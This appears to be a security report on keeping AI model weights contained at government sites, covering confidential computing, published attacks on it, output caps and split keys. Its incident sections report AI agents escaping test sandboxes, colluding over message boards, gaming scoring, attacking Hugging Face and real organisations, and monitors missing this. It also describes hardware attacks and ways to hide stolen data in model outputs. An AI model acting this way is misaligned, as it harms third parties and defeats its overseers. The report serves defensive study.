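On balance, a variant's weights are worth protecting during the months when it is ahead of every downloadable model, but the case weakens as the variant ages. If the Department of War keeps a version of Claude Gov unchanged for a year, open-weight models will probably have similar general ability. Guarding its weights would then matter mainly because of what Anthropic or the government had added, such as specialised skills or knowledge from classified documents. Open-weight models would not gain these simply by becoming more capable overall.

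## Can a contained variant still cause harm outside its deployment?

An operator can keep a variant's weights in one place and still fail to contain its actions. In July 2026, AI agents in a test environment at OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The agents ran on models with reduced safeguards, which OpenAI had meant to keep off the internet. Nobody has reported that the models' weights left the company.

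### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that each require a working attack on software with a specified flaw. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had reduced the models' refusals of hacking requests and left out the classifiers that screen its customers' requests, so that it could measure the most the models could do. Each agent (one running session of a model, not a new copy of the weights) worked in a sandbox without direct internet access.

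Two models took part in the break-in. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and the other was an internal research model of similar scale. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few staff used it, and OpenAI never meant to release it. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages.

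The table follows the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note for other agents in the package service | Did not notice |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | An internal team saw some of this at about the same time |
| 26 June | Gained administrator rights over the service | Received an alert the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
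| 4 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Revoked the agents' access, rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Did not notice |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19 July | Took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters | Received an alert and began stopping the tests |

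The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and gained full control of at least one. They took credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems, some private data and four private code repositories. Within 13 hours, they had gone from having access to a single server to having administrator access on several clusters. The research model did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol agents repeated one of the attacks and copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. The agents also used other people's accounts on four further services.

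Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and that it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. OpenAI realised this on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's platform.

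Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three, from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the risks of advanced AI, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

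Many of these agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They had already worked out the answers but thought the scoring program would also check how they got them. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's scoring program did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read the very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact their report, but they say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

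### What went wrong, by OpenAI's account

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) separates the models' behaviour from failures in safeguards, monitoring and the response to early warnings.

During training, the research model was sometimes rewarded for cheating, for example by tampering with parts of the system it was not supposed to use, and it cheated more often as training went on. It also rarely gave up. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents also took instructions from one another. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Some agents refused to take part in the attack, so their training still had some effect, but more than half of the agents on the message board joined.

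Customers' versions of OpenAI's models come with system prompts that tell the model to stay within bounds. OpenAI also offers a reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they run. The test had neither of these safeguards, and its hacking classifiers had to be off for it to work. But OpenAI could probably have kept the reviewer, at least if the reviewer could distinguish an attack on the assigned target from an attack on a third party.

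OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. The monitors covered many of OpenAI's large training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not these tests.

The failure to act on early warnings is the hardest to excuse. A team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. In June, the monitoring tool raised an alert and staff traced it to the right test, but they let the test continue. When the package service failed in July, the people leading the response did not understand why the message board mattered, so they treated the problem as a compromised server and restarted the tests.

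### What the missing safeguards might have done

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than 100-fold when the model ran with the production system prompt and harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. OpenAI had used simpler, more generic prompts in the original test.

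This is encouraging for anyone who needs a variant that will hack, because the improvement did not come from the hacking classifiers. A developer could switch those off for a customer and keep the instructions to stay within bounds. But if the 100-fold reduction had applied evenly to the 700 agents that joined in, about seven would still have attacked Hugging Face, though with far fewer others to help them. It is also unclear whether the instructions would work as well among hundreds of agents urging one another on.

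OpenAI also estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents had been on the internet since 8 July, three days before the breach, so that alert could still have come after they left the sandbox. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, and they did not act on one in June.

OpenAI, which had the accident, estimated both figures afterwards. When it reviewed the old transcripts, it improved its monitors' ability to spot the kinds of behaviour it already knew had occurred, so they may be less able to spot new kinds.

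### AISI's test with the internet switched on

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in July 2026 in which agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. They did not need to break out of anything to do this, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' hacking classifiers. Its staff ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 runs in all, and the actions occurred in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

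In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent real people files and messages meant to get them to run harmful code, and one left public instructions that later agents found and used. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it said that several attempts nearly succeeded and were stopped by people's caution rather than by a technical barrier.

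AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network, on 28 July. Staff ended every run within an hour, but the unauthorised actions had begun on 25 July. Nobody was monitoring the agents' behaviour as the test ran. Mistakes in some of the prompts made the task seem impossible without going beyond its scope, but Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

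Later experiments suggest that the likelihood of such an attack depends heavily on the model. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues for AISI, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

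A better-behaved model would reduce the risk, but an operator can't predict how a new model will behave in every situation. AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

### Claude models on an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during these runs. All three incidents involved test environments from one outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

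The models had their normal safety training, unlike helpful-only versions, but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses for its public models.

Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company, but it attacked a real company with the same name and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

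The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records its first search had left out. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity.

Anthropic at first put most of the blame on the misconfigured environment and said the models had believed they were in a simulation. Its later assessment withdrew that explanation as too generous. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement, but the rate is still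 far too high for an operator to leave the internet connection open.

Anthropic also tested which safeguards would have caught the three main incidents. The hacking classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked all of them, but a customer who needs a model for hacking may have had those classifiers removed. New monitors that block actions as they happen also caught the behaviour reliably. Monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they treated the model's claim that its environment was simulated as true. This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's estimate, since OpenAI relies heavily on the same general method.

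### Whether any weights left

All these incidents involved actions that reached outside systems. None of the published accounts describes a model, or a person, copying weights out.

Anthropic comes closest to ruling out that a model sent its own weights elsewhere. In July it said that none of its models had done this or deliberately tried to escape, and that the tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. That statement covered the first three incidents, and Anthropic has studied the fourth less closely. AISI said that no agent had tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's systems, but its account does not mention weights.

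OpenAI's case is less reassuring because its agents attacked the company's own systems. On 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not say whether any of the secrets could have given access to its stored model weights, which it mentions only among the precautions it took afterwards.

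Copying out a large model would also have required sending out much more data than these attacks needed to. The largest file whose size OpenAI gives was 731 megabytes, and the agents were bringing it into OpenAI's network. A terabyte of weights is over 1,300 times larger. A 200-megabyte adapter is smaller than that file, so a route that agents open for their own purposes might be enough to copy one out.

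Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* treats a model copying itself to an outside server as a possible future step. It also describes an earlier case where another unreleased OpenAI model got onto the internet and posted its test results on the code-sharing site GitHub, despite instructions to keep them private. The public record is probably incomplete, because outsiders usually learn of such cases only when the company chooses to disclose them.

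OpenAI treated the weights as a risk after the incident. By 23 July it had shut down work that used the research model's family and locked down the weights. It moved the saved versions to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. On 29 July it shut down one more version, a little-used one that staff had initially missed. Even during an emergency, OpenAI needed several extra days to find every running version.

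### Separate layers of isolation

OpenAI has since required code from high-risk models to run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with restricted access to the real one beneath it. Separate network controls apply at the sandbox and at the wider cluster. OpenAI also removed the package service from this research environment and barred high-risk work from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service. These jobs may use only a cached internet service, and only when a task needs it. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits.

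The two layers help only if they fail independently. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100 chance of getting through each one. If the layers have nothing in common, its chance of getting through both is:

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

If both layers rely on the same package service, a flaw in that service can make both fail at once, and the chance of that may be close to 1 in 100 again. In July the sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but the service they were allowed to use did. OpenAI therefore also plans to isolate, restrict or replace any supporting service the agents can still reach.

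OpenAI has also extended its chain-of-thought monitoring, which must now cover all trial-and-error training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. This rule would probably have stopped the test that set off the June alert. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody responds.

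OpenAI had not finished building these measures when it described them in August, and no outsider has published a test of them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay in their test environments, and that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. Both views are reasonable, because Anthropic's agents used a connection that was already open, while OpenAI's found a way through a barrier.

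A customer's deployment may be harder to isolate than a laboratory's test. A security team often needs its variant to reach live systems, so the team can't disconnect the machine from the network. It can limit the variant to a list of approved addresses, as OpenAI now does for its research clusters, but the variant could still damage a system on the list or use that system to reach others.

A classified network keeps agents off the public internet, but they could still interfere with other systems on the same network. In the summer's incidents, the developer or tester could read the records afterwards, but Anthropic still took about seven months to find its first case. If the Department of War ran Claude Gov as an agent and the model strayed outside its task, the Department or its contractors would have to notice and step in, because Anthropic cannot see how it is used.

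## Which technical measures keep weights in one place?

When a developer installs a variant in a customer's building, the customer's staff run the machines that hold the weights. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists the basic precautions: encrypting the weights in storage and in transit, keeping them on secure servers instead of local devices, and restricting access to authorised people. These precautions leave the weights exposed while the model is running, because the server has to decrypt them. To address this, chip makers offer confidential computing, which runs the model in a protected part of the machine that administrators cannot read.

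### How confidential computing works

The developer first encrypts the weights on its own machines and keeps the key. The customer receives files that are useless without the key, so it can store them, back them up or lose a drive without exposing the model.

The customer's server then starts in a protected mode. Its main processor encrypts part of the memory with a key that the operating system never has, so an administrator who reads that memory sees only scrambled data. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The AI chips, which do most of the computation, need a protected mode too. When Nvidia's H100 chip starts up, a key fused into the chip identifies it, and the chip runs only firmware (its built-in control software) that Nvidia has signed (Nertney, 2023, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*).

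The next step is attestation, a signed proof of what the machine is running. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, which is a short number that changes if anyone alters the software. It signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chip's maker, and the AI chips sign a similar report. The developer's key server then applies a simple rule:

release the key only if the signatures are genuine and the fingerprint matches the approved software

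If both conditions hold, the key server sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected software can open. That software decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the AI chips. On the H100, this transfer goes through an area of memory that anyone on the machine can read, so the software and the chip encrypt everything they put there.

Sources disagree about whether the weights are encrypted in the AI chip's memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe them as encrypted the whole time, including there. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, write that the weights are unencrypted in that memory and the chip only controls who may read it. Jain and colleagues are probably right, because the encrypted channels that Asad and Grunseid measured all carry data to, from or between chips. Someone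 with the equipment to probe the AI chip might therefore recover the weights.

### What it stops, and whom the developer still has to trust

Confidential computing works best against the most ordinary leaks, because careless test copies and backups stay encrypted. An employee who wanted to leak the files, as one did with a Mistral model, would have only encrypted files to post. The customer also can't start a second installation unless the developer's key server approves it.

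The developer can also attach conditions to the key. If the approved software includes a monitor or classifier, a customer that removes it changes the fingerprint and no longer gets the key. Attestation could have given Anthropic a technical way to enforce its usage policy for Claude Gov if the Department of War had agreed. Gekker and colleagues see attestation as a way for companies in general to run their models on hardware they do not own and still control the weights.

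The developer still has to trust the chip makers, because the whole check depends on their signatures. Outsiders have trouble verifying how well the chips work. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of Nvidia's protected mode, calls the system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The developer's own software also has to be sound, since an attacker who finds a flaw in it may be able to make it send out the weights. The customer has to accept a program it cannot inspect while it runs. A customer that worries about poisoned updates, as the Department did, would want to examine the program beforehand, and could then use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had swapped it.

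Attestation also shows what software is running but not where. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the protocol that connects a user to a protected server. An attacker could let the user check a genuine server, then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected products including the system that processes WhatsApp messages with AI. A developer releasing a key to a customer's server over the same kind of connection would face the same problem.

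### What it costs, and how far along it is

Speed is no longer a strong objection to confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same server, which had eight Nvidia B200 chips, with the protection on and off. The protection slowed the models by about 1% to 3% in a well-configured system and by 30% to 40% in a badly configured one. The larger slowdown occurred mainly because each command to an AI chip took about 12 microseconds longer. In one synthetic test, a step that sent about 181 commands separately took 2.4 times as long with the protection on. When the commands were bundled, the protection made the step only 4% slower.

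A site that needs 64 AI chips without protection would need the following:

at a 3% loss: 64 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 66 chips

at a 35% loss: 64 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 99 chips

Training had a higher overhead, at 10% to 13%, because the chips constantly exchange encrypted data. The overhead would affect a customer that wanted to fine-tune its variant on site.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, though they note that Nvidia reports similar ones. They measured a single server, while the largest models need several, and did not test whether the protection works. Jain and colleagues cite earlier estimates of a 10% to 20% delay and write that most models still run without this protection.

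In their field-wide agenda of July 2026, Gekker and colleagues describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems. Microsoft and OpenAI are building confidential systems for running models, as are Amazon and Anthropic. But no common standard exists for attesting chips from different makers, and operators are unsure how to investigate an incident when they cannot look into protected memory. Most of the work covers running models rather than training them, so a variant may be exposed during training.

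In November 2026, AMD announced that its processors would support the first of Google's own cloud AI chips to offer confidential computing. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel plans to add protected links to other devices and improve attestation, but has given no dates.

### Attacks on the protected chips

Between 2025 and 2026, researchers broke these protections several times, often with cheap equipment. Most of the physical attacks exploited a compromise in how server chips encrypt memory. Intel's early protected chips covered a few hundred megabytes, which was little enough for strong encryption. Server chips may have to cover terabytes, and they use a faster scheme:

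stored data = encrypt(key, address, contents)

Nothing in this formula changes over time, so the same contents at the same address always encrypt to the same ciphertext. An eavesdropper can't decrypt the memory but can see when a value repeats, and can sometimes work out a secret from the pattern. The processor also can't check whether the data it reads back is current, because an old value still decrypts correctly. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two of the attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, to this unchanging encryption.

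In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed a device between a server's memory and its socket. They built it from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. They extracted the key used to authenticate Intel's attestations from a fully updated machine, and could then sign a false report for any computer. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting an attestation from a different machine. If someone used these attacks against a developer's key server, the server could release the decryption key for the weights to an unprotected computer.

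De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, went further with a device built from $159 worth of parts. It makes the memory discard selected updates, so the processor keeps using old data. On Intel's chips, this let the researchers read a protected machine's memory and forge its attestation. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD's chips was more limited.

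Two other attacks required no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how a malicious operator who controlled a server's start-up software could read protected memory and forge attestations every time. A month later, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) showed that an attacker using only software could extract a root secret from Milan, an older line of AMD server processors.

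| Attack | Published | What it broke | What the attacker needed | What the makers replied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Intel and AMD servers with older memory | A device in the server | Physical attacks are out of scope |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel's attestation, AMD's memory protection, Nvidia's check | A device in the server and control of its operating system | AMD planned no fix, Intel cited cost and Nvidia pointed to physical security |
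| Fabricked | April 2026 | AMD's memory protection and attestation | Control of the start-up software | AMD issued updates |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel's memory protection and attestation, AMD's to a lesser extent | A device in the server and control of its software | Physical attacks are out of scope |

Chip makers fix software attacks but not physical ones. AMD assumes that a cloud company might tamper with the start-up software, so it treated Fabricked as a fault and repaired it. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it does not plan to mitigate TEE.fail, because physical attacks fall outside what the product is meant to withstand. Intel told Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, that full protection would significantly raise the cost of ownership. According to Chuang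 and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing chips with an update. Servers bought today will probably keep this weakness for as long as they run.

All three makers exclude physical attacks, but buyers could easily miss this. Goodin found that Nvidia claimed to protect against "anyone with physical access to the servers". Anthropic had also written that this kind of hardware includes protections against physical attacks. A developer negotiating over a variant should therefore read the makers' technical documents rather than their marketing.

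### When the customer owns the machines

These attacks are hard to carry out in a well-run cloud data centre. SecurityWeek lists the likely attackers as dishonest cloud employees, data centre technicians, law enforcement and people who tamper with memory modules before delivery. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that the attacker needs only one short visit and can do the rest in software. Goodin reports that one of the TEE.fail devices fits in a briefcase. A large cloud company has guards and strict procedures against such visits, and its interests usually differ from the customer's.

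If the customer owns the machines, the guards and technicians work for the customer. The customer can open a server at any time and controls the operating system, so it has both the physical access and the software control that the attacks require. Its guards will still keep out foreign spies, but they won't stop the customer's own management from making a second copy of the weights.

Even so, the protection makes such a copy harder to make. Instead of just copying a folder, an engineer has to obtain or build a special device, open a server and run an attack that took university researchers months or years to develop. That can't happen by accident, and a manager who ordered it would have trouble explaining it later. The skill required will fall, however, because the designs for DDRop are public.

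Developers can make forged attestations harder to use by releasing decryption keys only to chips on an approved list. An attestation key stolen from a processor bought online then won't work, so a thief has to attack one of the listed machines in its guarded room. Chuang and colleagues recommend this restriction, along with checks that a machine is in a secure location, and report that several blockchain services are introducing both. Developers have to update the list whenever a chip fails, which takes little work for one site but a lot for a public service.

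### Limiting what leaves the building

If someone does get at the decrypted weights, the site's network can still make them slow to remove. Brown and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Ryan Greenblatt to limit a server's uploads to roughly what its users need. This suits a single deployment much better than a public service. A thousand people who each receive ten pages of text a day need only about 30 megabytes between them, so the operator could set the cap at 100 megabytes a day. The following times apply to the 3.6-terabyte model in Brown and colleagues' example:

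no compression: 3.6 terabytes ÷ 100 megabytes = 36,000 days, or about 99 years

sixteenfold compression: 2,250 days, or about 6 years

a 200-megabyte adapter: 2 days

The cap on outbound data is inexpensive and works well for a full model, but an adapter can be small enough to fit under it, so the adapter still needs encryption as strong as the base model's. A separate device has to enforce the cap, since an intruder who controls the server could raise a limit set there. The cap also becomes less useful as people use the variant for more work. If agents send large files out of the server room all day, the operator has to raise the cap, which lets a thief send out that much more data.

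A thief working under a cap has to hide the stolen data in normal-looking traffic. A model can often choose between several equally good words, and an intruder who controls the choice can use it to encode data. If each choice is between two words, a thousand choices carry 125 bytes. Brown and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rinberg and colleagues of a countermeasure called inference verification. In outline, a second machine runs the same request with the same random numbers and compares the answers. Fixing the random numbers leaves few free choices in which to hide data.

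Checking every answer would roughly double the computing bill, but a sample may be enough. Suppose the operator checks 1 answer in 100 and each check reliably spots an altered answer. The chance that 500 altered answers all escape is:

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%

Copying a whole model out through its text answers would require far more than 500 answers. In practice the checks would be less reliable, because different chips round numbers slightly differently and a genuine answer may not match exactly. The second machine also needs its own copy of the weights, so it has to be in the same protected room. These checks don't prevent distillation, which uses the model's genuine answers.

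Brown and colleagues also tested defences in the weights themselves. One makes the weights harder to compress, and another keeps changing them during a slow theft. They considered both promising but preferred a way of tracing leaked copies.

Disconnecting the site from outside networks blocks most remote theft but complicates attestation, because the customer's server can no longer contact the developer's key server. The developer must either install a key server on site or have a courier carry the attestation out and the key back in. Security updates also have to arrive by courier. A site that waited three months for one would have remained exposed to an attack like Fabricked for that long after AMD published the fix.

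### Requiring two people

Many organisations require two people to approve a dangerous action, such as opening a vault. An operator can apply the same rule to releasing a key, changing the approved software or entering the server room.

For keys, secret sharing, a cryptographic method dating from 1979, can enforce the rule without relying on people to obey it. In its simplest form, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person holds one point on the line. Any two people can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key. One person alone learns nothing about the key, because a single point is consistent with every possible key.

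A rough calculation shows how much this helps against insiders. Suppose ten people have access and each has a 1% chance of being willing to steal the weights:

at least one is willing: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

at least two are willing: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.4%

Requiring two approvers protects the weights from a rogue employee, who would have to find a willing accomplice at some risk to both. But this assumes that the approvers decide independently, and if both work for the same agency, a superior can order them to help. To protect the weights from the agency itself, one of the approvers has to work for a different organization.

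Human reviewers also become less careful when they have to approve requests often. Gekker and colleagues warn that AI agents could make so many requests that tired reviewers approve everything. They also advise against having one AI agent review another, since models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes and be vulnerable to the same tricks. Key releases are rare enough for people to handle carefully, as long as the site doesn't need one after every minor fault.

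### Hardware built for the weights

Gekker and colleagues consider confidential computing too weak against the most capable states because it depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights. They propose a secure weight module, a sealed device that stores the weights and also runs the model. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose commands. Users could send it questions and get answers, but it would have no instruction for reading out the weights. If someone opened the device, it would erase its secrets.

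Banks and certificate authorities already keep cryptographic keys in sealed modules, but those do fairly simple calculations. A weight module needs a full AI chip inside the sealed case, with cooling and fast connections to other modules. Gekker and colleagues suggest it should lose less than 10% of its speed. They cite leading firms' estimates that resistance to tampering by states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and they expect the complete module to be several years away. Even then, people could distil the model from its answers. The designers hope to limit this by returning less information with each answer, but that remains an open research problem.

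TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes processors with a second layer of silicon that detects physical attacks and stops the chip from starting if someone removes the layer. AMD expects samples in the second half of 2027 and says that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof". The chips are for products such as defence systems and network equipment, not for running the largest models, but they might suit the small models on vehicles and drones, which enemies can capture.

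CloakLM requires no new hardware. Ordinary software stores a model's weights in large continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order, so someone who captures the raw contents of memory can reassemble the model. CloakLM shuffles the weights within and between layers and scatters them across the AI chip's memory. It also shapes the traffic between the processor and the AI chip so that a thief can extract less from it. The model's software keeps a map of the weights' locations. In tests by Jain and colleagues on Llama and Qwen models, it ran at nearly full speed.

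CloakLM helps against another customer on shared machines or an outsider who taps a cable, but not against whoever controls the server's operating system, because that person can read the map. Jain and colleagues exclude such attackers and say they aim to make theft harder, not to keep the weights secret. On a customer's own machines, CloakLM would therefore be useful mainly inside confidential computing, which hides the map from administrators. There it might protect the unencrypted weights in the AI chip's memory from someone with a probe.

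### A variant on a disconnected government site

Suppose a government agency wants a fine-tuned variant for 1,000 analysts at a site with no outside connection. The developer wants to make sure that nobody can copy the weights unless several people collude or someone physically attacks the chips.

The developer encrypts the base model and the adapter and sends them on a drive. Before the servers arrive, the developer and the agency record the identity of every processor and AI chip and seal the cases so that nobody can add a device on the way. A key server in the same room holds the list of approved chips and the fingerprint of the approved software. The developer and the agency each hold a share of the decryption key. Once both have entered their shares, the key server gives the key only to the listed machines.

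The approved software contains the model and a monitor, and administrators cannot log in to the protected part. Answers reach the analysts' computers through a separate device that lets out at most 100 megabytes a day. Nobody may enter the server room alone, and two people check the seals after every repair. When the agency retires the variant, the two sides destroy their shares and wipe the key server, which makes any overlooked encrypted backup useless.

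| What must be in place | What it prevents | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption before delivery | Use of a lost drive or a backup | In ordinary use |
| Servers with confidential computing | Copying by an administrator | On sale, but most models run without it |
| Keys only for listed chips and software | A second installation | Feasible, with no common standard |
| A key split between two organisations | Approval by one side alone | An old method that someone would have to build into the key server |
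| A cap enforced by a separate device | Slow theft of the full model over the network | Feasible with ordinary equipment |
| Checks for data hidden in answers | Theft disguised as normal use | Research |
| Two-person entry and sealed cases | A quick visit to install a device | Familiar practice in secure buildings |
| A secure weight module | A physical attack by the site's owner | Research, several years away |

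With every measure in place except the two research items, a single careless or dishonest employee would have great difficulty getting a usable copy. An engineer who copies the files gets only encrypted data, as does an administrator who searches the memory. A technician installing a device would need the other person in the room not to intervene, and one of them would also have to control the server's software or recruit someone who does.

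An undiscovered software flaw could undo this. Fabricked, a flaw that AMD has since repaired, would have let one person who controlled the start-up software read the weights without touching the hardware. The agency should therefore use recent chips, and the developer should withhold the key from servers with outdated firmware. Neither can test the design fully. Gekker and colleagues write that no commercial security team can properly imitate attacks by the most capable states, so they would need help from a government's own specialists.

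The split key will probably be the hardest part to negotiate. A server that loses power has to obtain the key again, and the agency will not want to wait for the developer's representative during an operation. The Department would probably see the developer's share as the kind of supplier veto that Hegseth rejected. A third share could solve this if an independent body held it and any two shares were enough. The agency could then restart the variant without the developer, but it would still need the independent body.

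These measures would not stop an agency determined to copy the variant. It employs the guards, technicians and administrators, and once its chips have the key, it can attack them in its own building without anyone else's share of the key. Until secure weight modules exist, the developer's best protection is probably to have someone from outside the agency on site. As a model for assessing AI security, Gekker and colleagues mention the inspectors whom the US nuclear regulator stations full-time at reactors. If such an inspector had to be present whenever anyone opened a server, the agency would also need the inspector's help, or would have to break the seals and explain it afterwards.

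## Can a leaked copy be made useless, less dangerous or traceable?

Guards and locks cannot guarantee that no copy will leave a site, so a developer should also plan for a leak. That planning can start before the variant exists, because some customers do not need a separate set of weights.

### Relaxing safeguards for one account

A developer can relax the safeguards outside the model for one customer's account without changing the weights, as Anthropic does when it offers the model behind Fable 5 as Mythos 5. This creates no variant file that could leak. When the customer's project ends, the developer restores the safeguards and has no copies to find and delete.

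By May 2025 Anthropic was letting some users reach models without its classifiers' restrictions, and by September 2026 it was approving accounts by email. *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), which one customer put online, states that Anthropic has adjusted the safeguards on the listed accounts to allow the uses the customer described. The programme used to have a single level of access, but *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has listed three since October. Anthropic does not offer one of them, Specialized Access, through other companies' platforms.

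The setting can be partial. According to Cycode, a security company in the programme, Anthropic can lift its blocks on work with a clear defensive purpose, such as exploiting a flaw to test it, but keeps those on ransomware and mass data theft for everyone. In an early application form, *Cyber Use Case*, Anthropic also turned away organisations whose conversations it does not store, and told them to set up a separate workspace with storage switched on. Anthropic gave up some of its power to block requests but kept the records it would need to investigate misuse.

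Government testers have used the same arrangement. TechInformed reports that when the British and American AI institutes compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with closed American models, they ran the American models with the external safeguards off, while the public versions kept them on.

This design fails when the refusals that block the customer's work are trained into the weights. OpenAI needed GPT-5.5-Cyber partly because ordinary GPT-5.5 would not attack a live machine, even for a verified defender. A developer could instead train one model to refuse less whenever the system prompt states that the user is verified. That would avoid the need for a second model, but anyone who stole the weights could write a system prompt containing that statement.

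It also fails when the customer runs the model. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey of research on safeguards for downloadable models, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note that anyone with access to a model can trivially disable filters outside it. Attestation could prevent this on protected chips, but not on a leaked copy running elsewhere. For a disconnected site, the developer therefore has to consider changing the model itself.

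### Locks that need a key or a particular chip

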